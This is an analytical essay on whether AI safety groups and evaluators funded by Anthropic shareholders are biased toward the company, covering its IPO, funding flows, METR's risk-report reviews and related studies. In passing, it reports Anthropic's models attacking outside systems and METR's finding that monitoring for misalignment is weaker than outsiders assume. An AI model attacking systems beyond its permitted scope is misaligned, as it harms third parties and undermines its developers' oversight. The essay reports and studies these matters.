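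A group may also avoid criticizing the lab because it expects that to annoy its funder. This could happen even if the funder would welcome the criticism but has never said so. In an online discussion of Anthropic's early backers, a newcomer to the field reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to advocate publicly for safety policies, out of fear of hurting Anthropic. This is secondhand, and the newcomer called it anecdotal, so it illustrates how the effect could work but doesn't show that it happens. The fear could also have little to do with shares, since funders have friends and former colleagues at the labs.

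The last possibility is motivated reasoning, the tendency to look harder for flaws in evidence when one dislikes the conclusion. A researcher affected by it sincerely believes what she writes. She must have some idea that one answer would cost her money, but she doesn't have to notice that this is affecting her or calculate whether her report will move the share price. The computer engineer Wei Dai said he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to become biased in the company's favor in his thoughts and speech. Motivated reasoning is the hardest mechanism to rule out in any one case, because a biased researcher and an unbiased one who reached the same conclusion could give identical arguments for it.

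### A worked example

In an invented example, a foundation holds $10 billion, including $7 billion in one lab's stock, and pays out 5% a year, or $500 million. If a new policy cuts the stock's price by 30%, the foundation loses $2.1 billion, or 21% of its portfolio. At the same 5% rate, its yearly payout falls to $395 million.

One of its grantees is a safety group with a budget of $10 million, of which $3 million comes from the foundation. If the foundation cuts every grant in proportion, the group loses 21% of that $3 million, or 6.3% of its budget. That would hurt, but most organizations could survive it.

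The foundation would not have to cut in proportion. It could keep its grants at $500 million by paying out a little over 6% of what it has left. Or it could protect its other programs and cut the whole $105 million from its work on AI.

| What happens after the policy passes | Yearly loss to the $10 million group |
|---|---|
| The foundation raises its payout rate to keep grants level | Nothing |
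| The foundation cuts all grants in proportion | $630,000 (6.3%) |
| The foundation takes the whole cut from a $200 million AI program | About $1.6 million (16%) |
| The foundation drops the group | $3 million (30%) |

Losing the funder's goodwill costs the group nearly five times as much as a proportional cut. A group concerned about its budget should therefore care much more about keeping that goodwill than about the stock. An annoyed foundation could cause the same loss even if all its money were in government bonds.

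Suppose instead that the group gets the same $3 million a year from its own endowment, which would have to be $60 million at a 5% payout. If all of that is in the lab's stock, the policy wipes out $18 million, nearly two years of spending, and reduces the yearly payout by $900,000, or 9% of the budget. With the foundation's mix of 70% lab stock and 30% other assets, the yearly loss would again be 6.3% of the budget. The group's leaders see this loss on their own books, and no funder can cushion it. But unlike the leaders of a group whose funder holds the stock, they can sell the shares whenever they like.

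The foundation has far more money at stake than the group. If the group's campaign makes the policy one percentage point more likely, the expected cost to the group is 1% of $630,000, or $6,300 a year. The expected cost to the foundation is 1% of $2.1 billion, or $21 million. On these figures, the group has almost no financial reason of its own to keep quiet, but the foundation might have a reason to discourage the campaign. That depends on what the foundation wants the money for. If its main purpose is to reduce the danger from AI, and it thinks the policy would do that, the added chance of getting the policy may be well worth $21 million. The choice is harder for a foundation that would have spent the money on malaria.

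The 30% fall is also not extreme, since Anthropic's stock lost more than that within days of its IPO. Ordinary trading is a bigger risk to a group that depends on this stock than any law the group might support. The group could protect itself from that risk by asking its funder to diversify, but not by softening a report.

### Which policies would lower the stock

The example assumed that the policy was bad for the lab. For many policies that safety groups discuss, it is unclear whether the lab would gain or lose, so it is also unclear which position a group biased by the stock would take. The rough judgments below treat Anthropic as the lab and compare version 1 of the charge (stock makes groups lenient) with version 2 (stock makes them exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out competitors). Preemption means a federal law that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws.

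| Policy | Likely effect on Anthropic's value | Version 1 predicts that exposed groups will | Version 2 predicts that exposed groups will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training stronger models | Large fall, worst if Anthropic pauses alone | Oppose it or avoid the subject | Warn of catastrophe but stop short of a binding pause |
| Licensing before training or release | Unclear, since delays cost money but fewer rivals get in | Oppose it | Support it |
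| Liability for harm | Probably a fall | Oppose it or ask for a cap on damages | Show little interest, unless it comes with an insurance requirement that startups can't meet |
| Mandatory outside audits | Small, in either direction | Prefer voluntary audits | Support them |
| Transparency rules | Close to zero, perhaps a slight rise | Support them as a substitute for stronger rules | Support them |
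| Preemption of state law | Probably a slight rise, depending on what replaces the state laws | Support it | Oppose it, unless the federal rules are just as demanding |

A pause in AI development is the clearest case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up AI research, and estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company with commitments that large needs better models to sell. He concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, though it will admit outside evaluators even if other labs don't. This makes commercial sense, because a lab that stopped alone would lose customers to the others.

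The stock market gives a little evidence on the same point. It reacted only slightly to Amodei's September call for a slowdown (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). According to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, the Nasdaq fell 147 points that Monday, which is well under 1%. Investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen. They sold much more heavily in November, after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, and the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Market drops usually have several causes, but the difference is consistent with investors caring more about limits that might really bind.

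Licensing's effect on the value of a lab's stock is much harder to predict. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that the risks Anthropic described to investors include the White House's pre-deployment framework for AI models. In June, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on the labs should have seen government intervention coming. But his complaint was about government reacting to each new model as it appears, which he said has a "chilling effect" on research. Compared with that, a licensing law with fixed rules might raise the value of a large lab, especially if startups struggled to get licenses.

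A policy's details may matter more than its name. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes a bill that Anthropic's representatives have quietly promoted in Congress. It would let the government block a model's release if there were an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people. The company would rarely lose a sale because of such a narrow power, whereas having to get a license for every large training run could delay it by months.

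Liability fits version 2 worst. A startup with no money can't pay a large judgment, so the threat of one matters most to a company with a lot to lose. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A law that requires insurance is the exception. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, startups couldn't buy full coverage, but Anthropic might not be able to either.

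Audits and transparency rules cost a large lab little and might even help it. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers as risks to investors if one of Anthropic's models fails. An audit that prevented such a failure would protect the stock. The article also lists the possibility that stronger safeguards could slow releases as something for investors to watch, so the net effect on the stock could be negative. If Anthropic plans to admit evaluators anyway, a legal mandate would mostly impose new costs on its rivals. In a passage of the IPO filing that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors get. A rule that made everyone disclose would reduce that disadvantage.

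Preemption would save a national company from having to comply with many different state laws. It would also save the company's smaller rivals from this, and compliance is a proportionally greater burden for them. The two versions differ on preemption because of this effect on rivals. If Anthropic profits from state rules because they hold back startups, a group serving Anthropic's interests should want to keep those rules.

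Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth "relative to competitors". This appears to contradict version 2, and the company could face legal trouble for misleading investors. But the statement comes from a risk section, which lists what might go wrong. A lawyer drafting one would have no reason to add that the same rules might keep out competitors, so the passage is only weak evidence that they wouldn't. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic also warned that its advocacy could bring political retaliation, such as investigations or worse treatment in government contracts. So campaigning for a rule could hurt the stock even if the rule would help the company once passed.

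Both versions predict support for transparency rules, so that support is almost no evidence for or against either. Positions on licensing and preemption are much more informative, because the two versions predict opposite positions. Support for a binding pause is evidence against both versions, but it is weaker evidence if the pause has no chance of passing, because then the supporter isn't risking anything.

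Uncertainty about which way stock would push a group's position also makes statements against interest less persuasive. In an online discussion of equity at Anthropic, one commenter suggested that a warning might be more credible from someone who would lose money if people heeded it. But the commenter doubted that this works on the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest and many already believe that talk of extinction is good for business.

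### Defenses from people with a stake

In discussing his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, Jaan Tallinn argued that AI would not have advanced much more slowly without his money. He wrote that people who ask why he invests usually imply that it would have. In his view, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and in most alternative histories he can imagine, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start. He allowed that having sympathetic investors might have helped the company recruit its first staff.

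He also conceded that the criticism is fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, which tells people, roughly, to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Even if one investor's refusal achieved nothing, a refusal by every investor who worried about AI might have achieved something.

Tallinn's argument that Anthropic could have found other investors is plausible, and one of his critics in the discussion accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. But the argument doesn't answer the charge of bias. If other investors would have bought the same shares, Tallinn's purchase mainly changed who owns them, and that ownership creates the conflict of interest. Safety groups do get money that a venture capitalist would probably have spent on something else, which may well justify the conflict, but the critics are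 concerned with the conflict itself.

Tallinn's better argument is that his philanthropy is needed more if AI progresses faster. AI stock presumably does best in that case, so a successful pause would lose him money when there was less need for it. An investor who really thinks this way has little reason to resist a pause. The argument doesn't address the incentives of grantees, who would still lose part of their budgets and perhaps their jobs.

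In 2024, Holden Karnofsky was moving from Open Philanthropy to a role that touched on national policy. A reader guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from an AI pause, and asked whether he was trying to convert his wife's Anthropic equity to cash. Karnofsky answered that selling was her decision and that she had no plan to sell all of it. He said the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how the company was governed. Selling also wouldn't do much about his conflict of interest, because he would still be married to the president of Anthropic. He said the conflict was significant and wasn't going away, though he would have no authority over grants in the new role. He added that people would have to decide for themselves how much to discount what he said.

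He is right that equity isn't his only tie to the company, and probably right that the marriage is the stronger one. But by Thompson's standard, the marriage plus a fortune in equity is presumably a worse conflict than the marriage alone. The point about voting rights was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Mowshowitz reads the IPO filing as letting the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special Class F share, so a founder could apparently sell a lot of ordinary stock without giving up much control.

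Leaving readers to discount Karnofsky's views works when they can check his arguments, such as one about liability law. But outsiders can't check judgments that rest on his private knowledge of Anthropic, and those may be the judgments policymakers most want from him.

Karnofsky's strongest reply was that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. A pause is the policy whose effect on the stock is hardest to dispute. He also said that almost everything he advocated would lower the equity's expected value if it affected it at all. Nobody can be that confident about the milder policies in the table, and Karnofsky had a conflict of interest when he made the estimate.

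In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting stock when he might one day judge further training unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that staff could lose a great deal of money if, for example, the company dropped out of the AI race. He planned to take the stock for now and keep reconsidering.

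The employee, who had pledged half of their own stock to charity, thought personal wealth was the wrong thing to worry about. Colleagues had pledged vastly more, and much of it would go to causes the employee also cared about. The employee argued that somebody who cares about those causes already has "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" to want Anthropic to succeed commercially, even without owning shares. The company's donation match strengthens this argument. Another employee described the match as three to one for early staff, on up to half of their equity. On those terms, someone with $10 million in stock who pledged half would send $20 million to charity, including the match, and keep $5 million before tax.

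Even a safety researcher who owns no stock and has never taken AI money could want Anthropic's price to rise, because of everything that donated stock would pay for. This motive doesn't fit the crude picture of an employee who approves a dangerous model to get rich, but it implies that the bias is larger than the critics think and much harder to remove. By the same reasoning, Moskovitz and Tuna did not end their conflict of interest by giving their stock away.

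The employee also said they had never noticed their equity influencing them when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had little reason to be convinced, and said that friends, status and a secure job were much bigger sources of bias than the stock. If so, that is another reason to doubt that selling shares would make anyone impartial.

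Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If the argument about donations is right, selling that much would hardly have changed an employee's main reason to want a high share price, because most of their colleagues' pledged stock was still unsold.

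## What exposed groups and funders have said and done

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dustin Moskovitz said publicly that the company was moving too fast. In the New York Times report that Jacobine reproduces, he said that he and Cari Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Defenders of the safety groups can point to this and several other cases from the same autumn. Critics can cite cases of their own, such as safety ratings that put Anthropic first and come from groups with ties to one of its investors. The strength of each case as evidence depends on what the speaker had to lose at the time and whether the position would have hurt Anthropic.

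### Moskovitz's call to slow down

Moskovitz and Tuna had already given their Anthropic stock to a nonprofit, so he had no personal wealth at stake. A fall in the stock's price would still reduce the money available for causes they support.

A slowdown would probably lower the share price. But Moskovitz asked every frontier lab to slow down at once, which would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. By November this was also close to Anthropic's own position. Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and the heads of other leading labs had backed him, so Moskovitz was hardly defying the labs by repeating the call. Anthropic would have objected mainly to the word "racing". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety", whereas Moskovitz evidently thinks it has been racing in the ordinary sense.

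His statement is therefore weak evidence against version 1 of the charge (stock makes groups lenient) and no evidence against version 2 (stock makes them exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September call as an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). Anyone who reads Amodei that way can read Moskovitz the same way. Palihapitiya has invested in AI companies himself, so he isn't disinterested either.

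Dates are more useful against version 2. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. Moskovitz bought Anthropic stock in 2021, but according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, money from Good Ventures had been going to AI safety research since 2017, so the stock can't have caused his initial worry.

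Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. If alarm is that common among people without a stake, Anthropic stock isn't needed to explain it. The survey doesn't show whether Moskovitz is as critical of Anthropic as he would be of a lab he had never backed. He donated to OpenAI early on and later fell out with its leaders. The falling-out shows he can break with a lab he has supported, but it also gives him a reason to prefer Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

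### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before the shares began trading, a coalition of academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Frank reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) that about 430 people had signed by the evening of the first trading day.

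In a press release titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, said only that it had joined the coalition. This understates its role, since *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) names CAIS as the organizer, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. According to Constantin, CAIS also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. It objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models.

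CAIS spoke out, but it may not have had Coefficient funding at risk when it did. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that nearly half of CAIS's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). That was three years before the statement, and the money very probably came from Facebook rather than Anthropic, since Moskovitz and Tuna still held their Anthropic stock personally. If Coefficient was no longer funding CAIS by November 2026, CAIS had no grant from it to lose. A list of CAIS's 2026 donors would show whether it was still exposed.

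CAIS risked alienating future donors by attacking Anthropic the day before its IPO, when the company's employees were about to become some of the richest potential supporters of AI safety work. But CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, for a nominal salary. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed the statement, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared models. People in their position have little to lose by criticizing Anthropic and might even benefit.

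Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a better test case. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser included up to $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. MIRI therefore had indirect exposure to Anthropic stock, yet it campaigns for an international halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans, which is about the worst policy imaginable for that stock. Three leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also signed, and FLI probably owns AI-linked assets directly.

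The statement asks for no particular law, so its effect on Anthropic was probably reputational. It had no visible effect on the price of the shares, which rose on their first day of trading and later fell steeply along with other AI stocks.

Unlike most criticism from safety groups, the statement counts against version 2 as well. The signatories accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", much like what David Sacks said about the company a year earlier. A group secretly helping Anthropic capture its regulators would have no obvious reason to publicize the scheme.

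None of the about ninety signatories shown on the website lists METR, Redwood Research, Coefficient Giving or the rating organization SaferAI as an affiliation, but the site doesn't show every signatory. A critic could take the absence of these groups as a sign that those closest to the money kept quiet. An evaluator also has a good professional reason not to sign, because METR would find it hard to publish an impartial review of Anthropic after signing a declaration that the company is unsafe.

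The hostility went beyond the signatories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the IPO, more than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Version 1 is therefore wrong as a description of the whole field, though it could still be right about the groups that depend most on people who hold the stock.

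### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's exposure to Anthropic stock is indirect and of unknown size, but its reviews matter more than an open letter because policymakers might rely on them. In 2026 it published three reviews, each covering part of a report in which Anthropic assessed its own models' risks.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people were using the model. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work.

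Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

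Two weeks before the IPO, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Defenders can point out that in these reviews METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning, both in the months before Anthropic filed to sell shares and just after. Critics can reply that METR accepted the conclusion Anthropic needed every time, and that criticizing the reasoning only makes the acceptance more valuable. The critics' reading is possible, but METR's agreement could simply be correct, and agreeing that a weak model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe does little to help Anthropic.

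Anthropic could also veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Such a veto is a serious weakness in principle, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows, but Anthropic allowed this one despite having good reason to dislike it. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

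The need for access gives METR a more direct reason for caution than stock does. Gyges complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* mentions the fear that an evaluator could lose future access over critical findings. But after METR's critical review in May 2026, Amodei named METR in September as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside the labs, and METR had extensive access for the November review. This suggests that METR had less to fear than its critics assumed, though one year with one company doesn't prove that criticism is safe.

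METR's stated reason for agreeing with Anthropic will stop applying as the models improve. If the models become much more capable, the safeguards stay about as weak, and METR still calls the risk low, the charge of leniency will be much more convincing.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published the confidential AI bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill proposed narrow powers to block dangerous models and would have overridden parts of state law. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law.

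Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the bill in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Others concerned the company's spending on computing power and the change to its scaling policy. He also cited a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. The letter attributed its models' attacks on outside systems to a misconfiguration and denied that the attacks were evidence of misaligned goals.

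In a long reply, Amodei described four of the complaints as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, but agreed that the company could have handled the bill, the letter and one other matter better. He also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's SB 53 and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. The criticism apparently had some effect, since Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

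This dispute is informative because versions 1 and 2 predict opposite behavior on preemption of state law, as they do on few other policies. Groups that had become lenient toward Anthropic should have welcomed the bill or kept quiet about it, and these advocates did neither. Version 2 would explain their opposition if strict state laws helped Anthropic by burdening startups, but Anthropic itself proposed overriding those laws, and a company's private lobbying is probably a better guide to its interests than an outsider's theory. If the bill served Anthropic, the advocates were working against the company under either version. This inference would fail if Anthropic were lobbying for something it believed was good for the world but bad for its own profits, which Amodei would presumably say it sometimes does.

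Calvin's criticism is relevant to the effect of stock only if Anthropic shareholders help fund Encode. The criticism may also have been fairly safe to make. Amodei called himself a fan of Calvin's work and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. This friendly reception doesn't make Calvin's points less correct, but it makes them weaker evidence that he would have spoken up if doing so had seriously hurt his employer.

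### Ratings from groups tied to Tallinn

The safety ratings give critics a stronger example. FLI, which Tallinn helped create, publishes an AI Safety Index, for which outside experts give companies letter grades. Anthropic, which Tallinn partly owned, came first in the December 2025 edition, as it had in the two earlier ones. It got a C+, slightly ahead of OpenAI, and Google DeepMind got a C.

The result helps Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful lab and can tell customers that independent experts agree. But an investor who arranged the result would probably have wanted a higher grade than a C+. The panel also gave no company better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans, the problem Anthropic says it was founded to address.

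David Krueger, a member of the panel, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement. A reviewer can grade Anthropic above its competitors and also call it unsafe without contradiction, because a ranking is only relative. Krueger did both, which makes it less likely that his grades were a favor to the company.

Another check for favoritism is how Anthropic scores with graders who have no connection to Tallinn. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept voluntary promises to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. This is slight evidence that FLI's ranking depends on who does the grading. But the promises covered many subjects besides catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could deserve first place on FLI's index but not on this one.

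SaferAI, which rates twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety, has closer ties to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as SaferAI's primary funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, which gives input on the rating method. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, and Anthropic consistently ranks first in its ratings.

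SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but the scores it lists (2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two. The first drop followed Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its scaling policy, which SaferAI thought had become too vague.

These downgrades refute the idea that Tallinn's money protected Anthropic's score. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that a rater with no ties would have lowered the score further or ranked a competitor first. Anthropic stayed in first place throughout, and customers probably notice the rank more than the score. An outsider could test the suspicion by applying SaferAI's published criteria to the same evidence without knowing which company it came from, though removing every clue to a company's identity might be hard.

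The arrangement is hard to defend even if both sets of ratings are fair, because the advisory seat creates a conflict of interest that SaferAI could easily remove by choosing a different adviser.

### Money for groups that want a pause

Critics also say that funders with Anthropic stock avoid groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. The evidence is mostly hearsay and inference, including a secondhand complaint that Open Philanthropy made public advocacy harder and Geoffrey Miller's prediction that the new money would go to technical work. In an online discussion of Anthropic's early investors, a commenter told Tallinn that buying into a lab can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticize the lab later. This seems plausible, and the social pressure would affect an investor even if the shares never rose in value.

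Coefficient's importance to the field is much better documented. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research reported revenue of about $10 million for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024. Coefficient later gave it a much larger grant. After Coefficient declined a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, he wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Both groups did technical work, so their experience shows how much depends on Coefficient's opinion, but not that Coefficient is biased against a pause.

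A funder could have other reasons to avoid pause campaigns. American private foundations face a heavy tax if they earmark grants for lobbying, although they can give general support to charities that do some. A funder might also doubt that protests work, or fear that they will alienate people who could be persuaded. In the same discussion, Tallinn said that uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms keeps coming up in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's debates. That is a reasonable answer, but a funder could ask for more certainty from a protest group than from a laboratory without noticing.

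Tallinn's record doesn't fit the complaint well. His published priorities for AI policy have included speed limits on computing and a global off-switch. PauseAI, the protest organization, has said it received $20,000 from Lightspeed, a grant program that he largely funded. That is a tiny sum, but the matching money for MIRI was substantial.

Tallinn also signed FLI's open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic had no model as strong as GPT-4 at the time, so the pause might have given it a chance to catch up. Signing the letter was therefore less clearly against Tallinn's interest than defenders sometimes suggest. His support for MIRI is better evidence that he will pay for work that could ruin his investment, because the halt MIRI wants would give Anthropic no such advantage.

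No comparable example exists for Moskovitz and Tuna, who give far more. Before November 2026, a defender could say that they disagreed with the goal of slowing AI down, but that is harder to argue now that Moskovitz says AI is moving too fast. The complaint will be much weaker if Coefficient starts to fund campaigns for a slowdown. If it doesn't, people will reasonably ask why, though the reason may have more to do with tactics than with stock.

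### Why examples can't settle the question

Somebody chose to mention each of these cases, and even a badly compromised group would give its defenders a few good examples. Suppose a captured group makes fifty public statements about AI companies, each with a 5% chance of being harsh on Anthropic. The chance that at least one is harsh is about 92%. An independent group with a 20% chance per statement would almost certainly produce one too, so finding one harsh statement barely distinguishes the two groups. Counting the harsh statements among all fifty would work much better, since the captured group would average two or three and the independent group ten.

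Critics can mislead in the same way by citing only the mild statements. Even a full count needs some measure of how much criticism Anthropic deserved, because a statement might be mild only because the company had behaved well that month.

A count would still miss whatever people decided not to publish, such as a critical paragraph that a researcher cut before anyone else saw it, or a topic that a group passed over for another. Some silence also has causes other than stock. Some of Anthropic's past severance agreements restricted former employees from disparaging the company, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns. Before that, an outsider could easily have mistaken a former employee's contractual silence for loyalty or concern about the share price.

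## Statistical studies that could detect an effect of the holdings

No published study seems to have tested whether AI stock holdings change what safety groups say. One of the nearest, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,664 substantive comments that businesses, universities, civil society groups and others had sent to US agencies about AI. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. But the study did not record which policies the commenters supported or who funded them, so its data can't show whether funding is correlated with policy positions.

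*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracks the funding of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, taking the funders' names from the acknowledgments. However, it examines which papers cite each other and does not cover anyone's policy positions. The same method would be hard to apply to letters about a bill, because they seldom list the writer's donors.

### What happened after companies gave to nonprofits

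The best model for a study of safety groups comes from research on corporate charity. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) asked whether American nonprofits become more useful to a company after the company's foundation gives them money. Federal agencies generally have to accept and consider written comments on the rules they propose. If a company and a nonprofit it funds make the same argument, the agency may think that two independent parties agree, because it usually doesn't know about the gift.

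The economists started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500. They found charitable foundations for 532 of these and used tax filings to identify the foundations' grants. They matched the grants to comments filed from 2003 to 2016, including about 16,000 by the companies and 52,000 by nonprofits that had received such grants.

In an average year, only 0.175% of the possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A gift from the company to the nonprofit in the same year or the year before was associated with a 76% increase in that rate. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a long-standing relationship between the two can't explain it. In the strictest version of the test, gifts made the year after a comment did not predict the comment, which is evidence against companies rewarding nonprofits afterward.

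The evidence on what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues used software to score how similar the vocabulary was in a company's and a nonprofit's comments. After a recent gift, a pair's comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more alike than usual for that pair. The difference is small, and even with 71,195 comparisons it was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. A less strict comparison, which did not hold the pair constant, gave 4.7% and was easily significant at the 5% level.

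Two comments can use similar words and still disagree, so the economists also scored how negative each comment was. A recent gift did not bring the company's and the nonprofit's scores closer together. They concluded that similarly worded comments were unlikely to have opposing messages. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result also means the study has no direct statistical evidence that nonprofits move toward their donors' positions.

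The gifts may have helped the companies anyway. When a company's recent grantee had also commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of the rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33% more often in these discussions.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits might change their comments in return for money, which resembles version 1 of the charge against safety groups (stock makes groups lenient). Or companies might give money to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a relevant rule comes up, which resembles version 3 (funders select which groups survive). One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute in 2010, and the next year both objected to a mortgage rule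 that would have favored large down payments. But Greenlining exists to help poorer families get credit, so it had a good reason to object even without the gift.

The results may not carry over to safety groups. The study left out companies' direct gifts and large gifts by their executives, because these can't be traced, and much of the AI money comes from wealthy individuals. The donors it studied were companies with an interest in the rule, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna are former shareholders who publicly disagree with Anthropic. Gifts seemed less likely to persuade nonprofits that focus on research or policy, as most safety groups do, to comment, though the evidence for this was marginal at best. But the effects tended to be stronger in concentrated industries, and only a few companies build frontier AI.

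*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated, so most of it probably has no political purpose.

### Designing the study for safety groups

A study could use the central idea of *Hall of Mirrors* and compare each safety group with itself before and after its exposure to a lab's stock changes. It would need a list of groups fixed in advance, so that nobody could add or drop one after seeing the results. The list of AI safety organizations in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) might serve as a start. The researchers would have to remove Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a British government institute. They would also have to add campaign groups such as PauseAI, because the list is of organizations that publish research papers. They should keep groups in the study even if they later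 close, or they would miss the effect that version 3 predicts.

#### Coding the positions

A study could take the groups' positions from consultation responses, letters about bills and published safety ratings. The 40 federal consultations that Tran and colleagues collected would supply some of these positions, and disputes over state bills would supply more.

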